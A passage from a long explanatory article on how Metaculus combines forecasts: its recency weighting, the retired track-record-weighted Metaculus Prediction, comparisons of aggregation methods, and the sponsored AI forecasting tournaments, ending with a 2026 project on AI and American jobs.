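| 100 | 5% | 4% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | less than 0.01% | 42 |

With 100 forecasts, the newest ten have about 43% of the weight. The newest forecast counts about 8,000 times as much as the oldest.

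The square root in the formula determines how many new forecasts it takes to move the Community Prediction. The forecast √N places before the newest has e^−½, or about 0.61, times the newest forecast's weight, because √(N − √N) is roughly √N − ½. The newest √N forecasts together have about 39% of the total weight in a very large crowd and somewhat more in a smaller one, which is enough to move the prediction noticeably but not to determine it alone.

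Suppose ten newcomers join a binary question with 100 forecasts, and all ten enter a higher probability than anyone before them. The newcomers get 42% of the weight. If the earlier forecasts were unrelated to when they were made, the Community Prediction would rise from the median of those forecasts to about their 86th percentile. An unweighted median would rise only to their 55th percentile.

The number of forecasters shown on a question page is therefore a poor guide to how many people are shaping the Community Prediction. On the GPT-5 question, 1,229 people had forecast by the end. If all their forecasts had still been active, the newest 47 would have had more combined weight than the other 1,182.

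Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the Community Prediction as "time-weighted", but the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their dates. If nobody forecasts on a question for a year, every weight stays the same, even though the newest forecast is a year old. A flat line on the graph can mean that forecasters have considered the latest news and kept their view, or that nobody has looked at the question.

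Before the site's 2024 rewrite, christian told programmers in *Updates to Metaculus API* that the Community Prediction would appear in the site's data as "recency_weighted". It would be separate from the Metaculus Prediction, a second combined forecast that has since been retired. On skills.sh, a website with instructions for AI agents, a guide to Metaculus data lists recency weighting as the default way of combining forecasts. Programmers can also request an unweighted version.

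### Dates, numbers and multiple choice

On numeric and date questions, Metaculus averages the forecasters' probability curves using the same recency weights. The headline date is the median of the averaged curve, which can differ from the median of individual forecasters' central estimates.

Suppose three people forecast when an event will happen. The table shows each person's probability that it will happen before the start of a certain year.

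| | Weight | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 | Before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest forecast | 22% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Second forecast | 33% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Newest forecast | 45% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| **Weighted average** | | **31%** | **49%** | **65%** | **80%** |

The three forecasters' own medians are the start of 2050, the middle of 2037 and the start of 2030. The median of these dates is the middle of 2037, but the averaged curve reaches 50% early in 2035. The newest forecaster is fairly confident of an early date, which affects the averaged curve but not the median of the three dates.

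An averaged curve also keeps extreme opinions that a median would discard. If someone with 5% of the weight is certain that the event will happen next month, the combined curve gives next month a probability of at least 5%.

The quartiles on a date question therefore reflect both how unsure each forecaster is and how much the forecasters disagree. A thousand people who all say "some time between 2030 and 2050" can produce much the same combined curve as a thousand who each confidently name a single year but choose different ones. A reader can't tell which is the case from the median and quartiles, though the forecasters' comments might show it.

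Disagreement can also make the headline date unstable. In an extreme case, one camp is sure that an event will happen between 2029 and 2031, and another is sure that it will happen between 2049 and 2051. The median is in 2031 if the first camp has 51% of the weight, but jumps to 2049 if that share falls to 49%. Real forecasts overlap much more, but a small change in weight can still move the median a long way when the combined curve has little probability near it.

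A single forecast can noticeably shift the median on such a question. Suppose 100 people have forecast, and the combined cumulative probability rises by three percentage points per year around the median. A new forecaster who puts all their probability on much later dates would make the median about a year later.

For multiple choice questions, Metaculus takes the weighted median for each option separately and then rescales the medians to add up to 100%. The example below has three forecasters, so the weighted and plain medians are the same.

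| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| **Median** | **30%** | **30%** | **20%** | **80%** |
| **After rescaling** | **37.5%** | **37.5%** | **25%** | **100%** |

Metaculus doesn't rescale question groups, so if it had asked about the same options in a group, it would have shown 30%, 30% and 20%. A group's total can also be more than 100%. Rescaling wouldn't work in general, because several answers in a group may be Yes. For example, a model released in 2027 makes the answer Yes for both "before 2028" and "before 2029".

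People can skip questions in a group, so each question may have a different set of forecasters. Suppose one question is about whether an event will happen before 2028, and another is about whether it will happen before 2029. If everyone forecasts on both at the same time and gives the later deadline at least as high a probability, the Community Prediction will too. But if people who expect the event soon answer only the 2028 question, the page can show a higher probability for "before 2028" than for "before 2029", which no consistent forecaster would give. A date question avoids this problem because each person enters one curve for all the dates.

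### Which forecasts count

Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default because the recency weights could easily give them disproportionate influence. A bot can submit a new forecast every hour, so on a question with 90 human forecasters, ten bots could keep their forecasts the ten newest and hold 43% of the total weight.

The rule excludes bot accounts, but people can still ask an AI model for a probability and enter it themselves. If many of them ask the same model, its errors will appear in the Community Prediction as if several people had made them independently.

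Human forecasters who update often have more influence on the Community Prediction. Each person has only one forecast in the calculation, but updating it makes it the newest, and newer forecasts get more weight. Someone who forecast once last year may therefore have almost no weight, even if they know as much as someone who updates every morning.

Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* announced a button that lets forecasters resubmit an old forecast with the same value. The site shows them a dated list of their earlier forecasts, which they can sort to find the oldest. Reaffirming can change the Community Prediction even though nobody has changed their mind. On a question with 100 forecasts, reaffirming the oldest one raises that forecaster's weight from almost zero to 5%.

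For most of the site's history, a forecast stayed in effect until the forecaster replaced it or the question closed. In early 2025, Metaculus told forecasters that they could withdraw a forecast if they didn't want to be responsible for updating it.

By default, a forecast lapses if the forecaster doesn't update it for 10% of the question's life. That is about five weeks on a one-year question and one year on a ten-year question. On a fifty-year question it is five years, so a forecast from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would stand until October 2027 without an update.

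Automatic withdrawal therefore has the least effect on the questions where old forecasts are most likely to be out of date. For example, the question about an AI winning gold at the informatics olympiad opened in 2022 and was planned to run for more than 57 years, so forecasts on it would lapse after more than five and a half years. It resolved within about three years, before the rule could have removed any forecasts.

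Recency weighting leaves old forecasts with almost no weight on busy questions. When they lapse, though, the remaining forecasts are renumbered, which changes their weights. If the oldest 50 of 100 forecasts lapse, the newest ten go from 43% of the total weight to 58% without anyone making a new forecast. The square root in the weighting formula rises fastest at low numbers, so the weights differ more sharply when there are fewer forecasts.

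Forecasts can also lapse in clusters. If 60 people forecast on a twenty-year question in its first week and never return, all 60 forecasts will lapse within a single week two years later. The graph may then jump without any related news.

### Where the method breaks down

When a question has few forecasters, one person can change the Community Prediction a lot. In the example of the five forecasts about a model release, the fifth forecast raised the weighted median from 30% to 60% in one step because nobody had given a probability in between. Such a jump looks like a response to important news, even if the fifth forecaster knew nothing the others didn't.

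Some AI questions have few enough forecasters for this to matter. Only 41 people forecast on the olympiad question, and if all their forecasts were standing, the newest eight together had more weight than the other 33. A reader of *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, an analysis of Metaculus questions, suggested drawing forecasters towards questions with fewer than ten people, for instance by showing how often someone had forecast on such questions. The reader acknowledged that popular questions may also be the more important ones.

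A burst of newcomers can dominate the Community Prediction on larger questions. Suppose a popular article links to a question with 100 forecasters, and 50 readers sign up and forecast. They are a third of the crowd but have about 91% of the weight. Metaculus gives a newcomer's first forecast the same weight as an update by someone who has followed the subject for years. The newcomers may know something useful, but they have all just read the same article. This is a particular risk for AI questions that journalists like to quote, because the coverage attracts new forecasters, who then help determine the number quoted in the next article.

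Someone could exploit this. If 13 fake accounts all entered the same probability on a binary question with 100 honest forecasters, they would have just over half of the weight, and the Community Prediction would be whatever they entered. Controlling a plain median would take more than 100 fake accounts. The effect would fade as honest forecasters responded, and on a busy question that might take only a few updates.

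The weights are most useful when an important event makes old forecasts obsolete. If a company unexpectedly releases a powerful model, a plain median of 100 forecasts can't fully reflect the news until about half the forecasters have updated, whereas the recency weights reduce that number to 13. But the first 13 to respond have probably read the same early reports, and they may be the people who react most strongly to news about AI. If they overreact, so does the Community Prediction, and it moves back only when calmer forecasters respond. A sharp jump on the day of an announcement may therefore be less reliable than the figure a week later.

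If only a few people update, the opposite problem occurs. Five new forecasts out of 100 have about a quarter of the weight, and the rest belongs to forecasts made without knowledge of the event. The formula gives these five the same weight whether they follow a major event or months without news.

*Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) proposes a method meant to distinguish the two situations. It uses change point detection, a statistical technique, to estimate when the pattern of forecasts last shifted, and gives the most weight to forecasts made since then. After a clear break, a few new forecasts could count for more than they do on Metaculus. If opinion has long been steady, older forecasts would keep more of their influence. Hassoun and colleagues found that their method outperformed standard ones and worked well across very different questions.

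A method of this kind still has to infer a change in the world from a change in the forecasts. If 50 newcomers with unusual opinions arrive at once, the forecasts shift much as they would after real news, and the method could give the newcomers most of the weight. Using track records might help separate the two cases, since a shift among forecasters who have been accurate before is better evidence of real news than a shift among people with no record.

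## Weighting forecasters by track record

From June 2017 to November 2024, Metaculus had a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to forecasters with better track records, and it then moved the combined result further from 50%. In most comparisons it was slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, but it did worse on some groups of questions.

### How the Metaculus Prediction worked

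Metaculus did not publish the formula but described its main steps. Each forecaster had a reputation score, which started at −0.5. Whenever a question resolved, the score changed according to how many Metaculus points the forecaster had earned compared with the others. Latecomers usually earned fewer points, so a low reputation score could reflect lateness as well as poor judgment.

The algorithm used these scores to weight the forecasts. This can work only if accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes a growing body of research in which they did.

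The last step was extremising, which moves a forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. For example, a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. With a power of 1.5, the odds become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. The same power changes 20% to about 11% and leaves 50% unchanged.

Extremising can improve a combined forecast because forecasters may know different things. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then learns a separate fact that justifies odds of 4 to 1. Both enter 80%, so their median is 80%. But someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the two had instead read the same article, 80% would be right, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. Metaculus forecasters can read each other's comments and see the Community Prediction, so they have a lot of information in common.

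The Metaculus Prediction was meant to be better than the best individual forecaster. Metaculus once asked its users whether it was better than every one of them. The median forecast from 83 people was 50%, and the question resolved No.

### How much more accurate it was

Most comparisons use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

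Like the Baseline score, the Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. If each event has a true chance of 70%, even a forecaster who correctly predicts 70% every time will average 0.21.

Metaculus compared its two combined forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021. Vasco Grilo's *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* compared them on all binary questions, averaging over the time each was open. A sceptical reader made the same comparison for questions from July 2018 onwards, when the algorithm had been running for a year. In 2023, Metaculus published a study of its questions about AI.

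| Binary questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved in 2021 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| All, in Grilo's comparison | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| From July 2018 onwards | 0.147 | 0.156 |
| About AI, in the 2023 study | 0.207 | 0.182 |

Grilo's difference of 0.005 is about what a forecaster would gain by assigning the right answer a probability of 65% instead of 64% on every question. The difference on AI questions is larger, equivalent to raising that probability from 54% or 55% to 57%.

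These comparisons test the whole package. None of them can separate the effect of the weights from the effect of extremising.

### The claim of a 24% advantage

One supporter of the method claimed that between 2015 and 2021 the Metaculus Prediction had beaten the community median by 24% on binary questions and 9% on continuous ones, which ask for a number or a date. The sceptical reader could not reproduce these figures. Across all binary questions, the reader found an advantage of 4% to 6% in Brier scores and 3% to 8% in log scores. On those from July 2018 onwards, the community median did better by both scores, whether the reader scored the forecasts when the question closed, when it resolved or over its whole life. On continuous questions, the Metaculus Prediction was still 3% to 5% better.

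The enthusiast then explained that the 24% came from a different figure, the "Metaculus postdiction". This is what the current algorithm would have forecast on an old question if it had been trained on all the other questions, including those that resolved later. The postdiction's average log score on 885 binary questions was 0.519, 24% higher than the community's 0.419.

Nobody could have used the postdiction at the time, because it used outcomes that were not yet known. It can show how well an algorithm fits past outcomes, but not how much the algorithm would have improved a reader's forecast.

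### The 2023 study of AI questions

Metaculus studied its AI forecasts partly to answer a claim that they were close to chance, which was based on a Brier score of 0.237 for a small subset of the questions. The study covered all 64 resolved binary questions in the site's AI categories, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, and 88 resolved continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people.

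The Community Prediction scored 0.207 on the binary questions, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Grilo got a similar figure, 0.210, and compared it with the 0.248 scored by a simple rule that bases each forecast on how often earlier questions in the same category had resolved Yes.

For continuous questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It turns a forecast about a date into many binary forecasts, one for each possible deadline, and averages their Brier scores. It therefore gives credit for near misses, unlike the log score. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score.

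| AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 binary (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 continuous (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction was better on the binary questions and worse on the continuous ones. One of the study's authors explained in a comment that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the continuous AI questions where it did worst, and that extremising increased the overconfidence. The Metaculus Prediction lost by more under the log score, which penalises overconfidence more heavily.

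The best-known AI questions have dates as answers, so the result for continuous questions is more relevant to them. But that result is only a small difference across 88 questions, many of which were about topics such as funding or research fields rather than general AI.

### A crowd of only the best

A simpler way to use track records is to count only the best forecasters. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 binary questions that each had at least 50 forecasters. For each question, the employee ranked the forecasters by their reputation before the question opened, then recalculated the Community Prediction using only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. The employee also recalculated it using only the remaining forecasters.

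The small groups almost never beat the full crowd on average. The best five forecasters did worse than the crowd even when the crowd excluded them. The best 30 did better than everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but always did worse on questions with more. Ten people picked at random did much worse than the best ten, so the reputation score did measure some forecasting skill.

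The employee also tried removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations, and the Community Prediction got slightly worse. One explanation is that the worst forecasters still know a few things that others don't. Another is that the cut mostly removed newcomers, who start with a negative score regardless of skill.

The test put small groups at a disadvantage because it scored forecasts over the whole life of each question. Someone in a crowd of 200 is usually updating, but ten people may leave their forecasts unchanged for months. A group of experts who all forecast on the same afternoon might beat the crowd that day and still do worse over two years. The test also had only 27 questions with 600 or more forecasters.

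Evidence from outside Metaculus is more favourable to selecting forecasters by track record. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence agencies, put its best performers into teams of "superforecasters". AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an estimate that these teams beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, apparently measured by Brier score. But the superforecasters also worked together, so their success isn't evidence that Metaculus could have matched it by reweighting people who forecast separately.

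Weights are also difficult to estimate. A forecaster with ten resolved questions may have a good record through luck, and weighting forecasters by such records adds noise to the combined forecast. A plain average often beats weights that ought to be better, which statisticians call the forecast combination puzzle. But *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that most of the weighting methods it tested beat both the simple average and the median. These methods used signs of good judgment, such as experts' reasoning and openness to changing their minds, which are available before anyone has a track record.

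### Good scores and useful contributions

A forecaster who copies the Community Prediction can be accurate without improving it. If the crowd says 90% when 60% would have been reasonable, someone who says 5% may get a terrible score but still move the crowd in the right direction.

nikos (2023), in *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction*, measured this directly. For each person on each binary question, nikos recalculated the Community Prediction as if that person had never taken part, and compared the Brier scores. The analysis left out questions with fewer than five forecasters and those on which the crowd was nearly certain.

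More than 90% of contributions changed the Brier score by less than 2%. The average contribution improved the Community Prediction even though the average person made it slightly worse, because most users forecast only a few times and the prolific ones produced much of the improvement. People who had forecast on at least 100 questions helped on average, though each contribution was still tiny.

Forecasters' accuracy was only weakly related to whether they improved the Community Prediction. Among those with an average Brier score of 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%, about as many improved it as worsened it. Even forecasts identical to the Community Prediction sometimes changed its score by more than 10%, probably because they kept the median from moving.

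Weighting forecasters by how much each had improved the crowd forecast would handle copying better than weighting them by individual scores, but these weights would also be noisy because the effects are so small. nikos also noticed that forecasts more confident than the crowd tended to improve it and less confident ones tended to harm it, which fits the case for extremising.

### The geometric mean of odds

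Several researchers prefer the geometric mean of odds to the median. This method multiplies everyone's odds together and, for N people, takes the Nth root. In the example of nine people who say 50% and an expert who says 5%, it gives 43% instead of the median's 50%. If the expert says 1%, it gives 39%. The expert gains influence by being confident, regardless of track record.

A prankster gains it too. One entry of 0.1% would drag the same nine people down to 33%.

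In a geopolitical tournament with 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions, the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremised version did best of all. A test on 847 resolved Metaculus questions gave the same order. These are the Brier scores with and without the recency weights that the Community Prediction uses:

| | No weights | Recency weights |
|---|---|---|
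| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every method by more than switching between methods did. The test seems to have used the crowd's final forecasts. Old entries are most out of date by then, so weighting by recency may help less earlier on. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.110, but only 722 of the questions had one, so that score isn't strictly comparable with the others. On the most recent 330 questions, the geometric mean of odds lost almost all its advantage over the median, scoring 0.090 against 0.091.

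Extremising the geometric mean with a power of 2.5 made the log score worse, while a power of 1.55 improved it. But in hindsight it is nearly always possible to find a power that would have helped. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident in the following period, so a power chosen from the early questions would have been too high for the later ones. When one analyst set the power each time from the previous 100 questions, the results over about 200 questions were almost indistinguishable from the median's.

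Ordinary extremising pushes forecasts away from 50%, but only 36% of the binary questions in a slightly larger sample resolved Yes. If the crowd forecasts 45% on a typical question, it has found reasons to think the event more likely than usual, yet ordinary extremising would lower the forecast. Pushing away from 36% instead improved the Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106. That test took the 36% from the outcomes of the questions being scored, although the share had been fairly stable over time.

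### Weighting by shifts in opinion

The kairosis method of Hassoun and colleagues doesn't use track records. It weights each forecast by the probability that it came after the last shift in opinion. To calculate this, it considers each point in the sequence of forecasts where the last shift could have happened. For each point, it sorts the earlier and later forecasts into five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and calculates how well a separate pattern for each group would explain them. It starts by assuming a one in ten chance of a shift between one forecast and the next.

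Forecasts rose in early August 2017 on a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. By October, the method weighted forecasts made since the rise at 0.8 to 1, and earlier ones at less than 0.25.

Hassoun and colleagues tested it on 650 Metaculus questions, scoring the forecast at an early, a middle and a late moment. These are the average Brier scores of the medians:

| Weights | Brier score |
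|---|---|
| Kairosis | 0.137 |
| None | 0.143 |
| Most recent 20% of forecasts only | 0.143 |
| Weights that shrink steadily with each newer forecast | 0.151 |

The last method discounted old forecasts so steeply that it did worse than using no weights. The test didn't include Metaculus's own recency weights, which are gentler. The data also didn't identify the forecasters, so a person who updated five times counted five times, whereas the Community Prediction uses only each person's latest forecast. It is therefore unclear whether kairosis would improve on what Metaculus displays. When the crowd overreacted to news, kairosis also moved in the wrong direction.

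### The retirement of the Metaculus Prediction

Metaculus stopped using the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, though old values are still available in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer. Metaculus gives no reason for the decision in its FAQ. One reason may be that the advantage was small. A formula that outsiders can't check is hard to justify for an improvement of 0.001, especially when anybody can recalculate a median.

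For comparison, the forecaster Charles Dillon estimated from Metaculus data that doubling the number of forecasters lowers the average Brier score by 0.012. Part of this drop may be due to which questions attract many forecasters, but it is more than twice the advantage Grilo found for the Metaculus Prediction. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the median's score by 0.013 in the test on 847 questions. On a typical binary question, Metaculus has probably gained more from having many forecasters and up-to-date forecasts than from weighting forecasters by track record. Binary AI questions may be an exception, since the Metaculus Prediction's lead there was 0.025, though on only 64 questions.

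## AI tournaments and question series, and who paid for them

Many of Metaculus's AI questions exist because an organisation wanted the answers. Open Philanthropy commissioned the first large set in 2019, and most later partners have also been concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In 2026 two philanthropies joined Metaculus in a project on AI and American jobs.

### The first questions and a separate site

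The earliest AI questions seem to have had no sponsor. Staff and users wrote them one at a time or in small sets, such as the Ragnarök series on global catastrophes. One question in that series is whether a global catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. By June 2026, 468 people had forecast on it, and the Community Prediction was 25%.

In July 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus a $100,000 contract for work on the future of machine learning, using funds from its programme on risks from advanced AI. Carl Shulman, an outside adviser, recommended the contract, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2019).

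A few months later, Metaculus began a series of AI questions on a separate site called Forecasting AI, and didn't publish them on its main site. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and experts on AI safety. The timing suggests that the contract paid for this series too.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) counted 34 resolved questions from the separate site. The average log score was 1.77 on the 11 questions with a number or date as the answer, on a scale where an even spread of probability scores 0. A later tournament open to everyone averaged 0.70. The invited group may have been better at forecasting AI, but it answered different questions, and 11 questions are too few to tell.

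### Forecasting AI Progress

The public tournament, Forecasting AI Progress, ran from December 2020 to May 2023 and had a prize pool of $50,000. Open Philanthropy also gave $121,124 to Hypermind, a company that runs prediction markets, to put the questions to its own forecasters. According to Open Philanthropy, the questions covered computing hardware, AI performance, research trends, and economic and financial effects.

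Metaculus planned three rounds of about 30 questions each, on the short, medium and long term. The rounds had prizes of $7,000, $9,000 and $7,500, and the five best forecasters over all three shared another $20,000. The rest of the money was for essays, which entrants had to support with forecasts. Metaculus also wanted a large set of forecasts about AI to train better methods of combining forecasts. Three of its six advisers worked at OpenAI.

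Open Philanthropy published Prieto's review of the results in July 2023, though Prieto wrote it in a personal capacity. By then, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved with a clear answer. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed. Its average score was 0.70, far below the 2.17 for all the site's questions with numbers or dates as answers. An even spread of probability would have scored better on about 30% of the tournament's questions.

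Prieto also checked whether forecasters had expected AI to advance too fast or too slowly, by looking at where each result fell within the forecast distribution. Over all the questions, results fell in the upper and lower parts about equally often, as they should if forecasters are unbiased. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors offset each other in the overall result.

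Some of the errors were large. When forecasters were too optimistic about progress, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of their distribution than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

One reading is that AI improved quickly on tests while its wider effects lagged. But Prieto doubted that all the questions measured AI progress. Several were about a ranking of the fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lacked the type of chip used to train AI. Others were about how many papers in a research field would appear over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the field's growth.

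These choices also affect how well Metaculus appears to forecast AI in general. In 2023 Metaculus counted 88 resolved AI questions with numbers or dates as answers, and this tournament probably supplied most of them. The site's record on such questions therefore largely reflected how well it forecast the indicators chosen for Open Philanthropy's commission.

### Workshops and policy research, 2023 and 2024

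The next major projects were smaller gatherings of experts. In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways to look for policies that would reduce existential risk from AI. Anthony Aguirre co-founded both organisations.

Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* explains how the organisers chose their questions. They wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how quickly AI had advanced, how many developers led the field, and whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts then listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. For the twenty or so most important developments, the organisers identified American policies and agreements between AI companies that might make a difference, and wrote questions about their effects.

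About 20 people took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. The median probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. With so few forecasters, one person changing their answer could produce a gap of that size. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the figures as fully authoritative.

The Future of Life Institute also helped pay for Threshold 2030, a conference that Metaculus and the research group Convergence Analysis held in Boston in October 2024. Thirty economists, AI policy experts and forecasters discussed three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030. In the most advanced scenario, AI outperforms people at all mental work, and participants wrote that unemployment could reach 40%.

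Participants' forecasts on Metaculus were much less extreme than the scenarios. *Conference Report Threshold 2030* gives a 9% fall in the number of programmers by 2030, a 6% rise in the number of physicians and a small rise in global unemployment. The forecasts differed from the scenarios because the organisers had asked participants to rely on their own beliefs, and participants mostly expected companies to take longer to adopt AI than the scenarios assumed. They also proposed more than 80 forecasting questions about AI's economic effects.

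Metaculus worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on a public tournament about China's ability to make its own AI chips. It opened in December 2023 with no prize money and eventually had 27 questions, according to Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023). Forecasters predicted what share of its revenue the American chipmaker Nvidia would earn in China, and whether any Chinese chip manufacturer would reach a fifth of the world market. *Metaculus Launches Chinese AI Chips Tournament* (christian and Aldred, 2023) states that the purpose was to support the think tank's research, which it hoped would improve American policy.

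A month later, Metaculus opened a series of questions on subjects from new AI models to the European Union's AI Act. Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024) credits most of them to a list that Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin wrote for the research firm Arb. They had recommended that Open Philanthropy use their list to direct forecasting and research. The series has no prize pool either, and the last questions are due to close in 2048.

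### Questions drawn from scenarios

Two Metaculus projects in 2025 were based on written accounts of the future. One used *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI begins to automate AI research in 2027, setting off an arms race between the United States and China. Metaculus turned the scenario's main milestones into a series of questions about AI capabilities, international rivalry and government oversight, and readers could suggest more. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced the series in June.

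In August 2025, Metaculus and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, reused the name AI Pathways for a public tournament. The institute had published two scenarios that it thought people often mentioned but seldom worked out in detail. One is about powerful AI tools that don't act on their own, and the other is about a decentralised world that prioritises defensive technologies. The tournament offered $5,000 in prizes to the eight people who wrote the best comments. Aguirre and Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, were among the experts consulted for the scenarios.

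Basing questions on a scenario makes it easier to explain why each question matters and lets readers see which steps forecasters doubt. It's harder to judge the scenario as a whole, because forecasters can find every step likely and still think the full scenario is unlikely. For example, five independent milestones with an 80% chance each have only a 33% chance of all happening. The questions also leave out whatever the scenario's writers didn't think of.

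### One commission from start to finish: AI and American jobs

A commission usually begins with a partner's question, which Metaculus breaks down into smaller questions with checkable answers. The public or paid Pro Forecasters answer these, and Metaculus publishes the results or delivers them to the partner. Its project on American jobs, which opened in 2026, is unusually well documented at each step.

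The partners were Renaissance Philanthropy, which designs and runs philanthropic funds, and the Schultz Family Foundation. Metaculus named both at the launch but did not say how much either had paid. The aim was to help officials, educators and employers, who rely on government employment projections that are published only every two years. AI and its use could change a great deal between projections.

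The question "How will AI affect jobs?" is too vague to score, so Metaculus had to choose what to measure. It chose 15 occupations or groups of occupations, including software developers, nurses and janitors, from the 830 occupations for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures. It looked for large occupations of public interest, and for a mix of those that earlier research rated as more and less vulnerable to AI. Other questions cover wages, working hours, university degrees and workers' use of AI.

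On the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the public page for the results, Metaculus thanks 33 people for their advice. They came from universities, colleges, think tanks and AI research groups, and two had ties to the partners. A few questions deal only with employment in Washington State. Metaculus cites the state's large technology and aerospace industries as the reason, but the Schultz Family Foundation also has its roots in Seattle.

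The questions also needed a reliable source for their answers. The bureau advises caution in using its occupational figures to measure trends, partly because it sometimes redefines occupations. Metaculus therefore decided to use the 2025 definitions throughout and to convert later figures if necessary. Otherwise, the number of designers could appear to fall because the bureau had reclassified some of them.

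A harder problem was that employment can fall for reasons other than AI, such as a recession. Metaculus added conditional questions to separate the causes. These are the median forecasts of the change in total American employment since 2025, as Metaculus showed them on 5 December 2026:

| Condition | Change by 2030 | Change by 2035 | Forecasters for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9% | −2.2% | 61 |
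| The US economy grows | −0.4% | −1.2% | 41 |
| AI stays at roughly its 2026 level | +0.9% | +0.7% | 48 |

The bureau projects growth of about 3% over the decade, about five percentage points above the main forecast for 2035. Forecasters seem to attribute about three of those points to further progress in AI, since the forecast is that much higher if progress stops. The other two could come from the spread of existing AI, which one Pro Forecaster expected to eliminate some roles even without further progress. They could also reflect doubts about the bureau's projection that have nothing to do with AI. These estimates are rough because different people answered each question. Metaculus has promised a comparison limited to its Pro Forecasters.

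Anyone can forecast on the questions. Metaculus also assigned five Pro Forecasters to them and required each to explain their reasoning, some of which it quotes on the Hub. Metaculus announced in *Labor Automation Tournament* that it had set aside $35,000 for prizes. The best commenters share $5,000, and $10,000 is for forecasts on questions that close by the end of 2030. The remaining $20,000 is for long-range forecasts, and Metaculus won't pay it until 2036.

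The Hub opened in April 2026 and takes the place of a final report. Its charts update whenever the forecasts change, and visitors can download the data. The Hub also compares the forecasts with research on which jobs AI could do. Teachers rank high in that research, but forecasters expect only a mild decline because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers rank low because their work is physical, yet forecasters expect robots to replace some of them by 2035.

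According to Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, forecasters expected employment to fall by 17.2% by 2035 in the most vulnerable occupations and to grow by 4.6% in the least vulnerable. The Hub now defines these groups as the three occupations with the lowest forecasts and the three with the highest, which makes the contrast wider than it would be for groups fixed in advance. By December 2026, the same calculation gave about −10% and +7%. If Metaculus used this method at the launch, either forecasters had become much less pessimistic in under eight months or different people were forecasting.

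Metaculus also publishes a measure of disagreement, which readers can't work out from the median and quartiles. It shows how far the average forecaster's distribution lies from the combined one. For the number of software developers in 2035, the distance is 12.1%, more than twice the 5.5% typical of the site. The median forecast is that their number will fall by 10.4%, but the quartiles range from a fall of 31.8% to a rise of 4.9%. A college planning its computer science courses should probably give more weight to that range than to the median.

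It is too early to know whether the forecasts have changed anyone's plans. On their podcast in May 2026, Frazier and Turan talked mainly about the gap between Metaculus and the bureau, but also about the forecast that wages could rise while jobs disappear.

### AI questions in general contests

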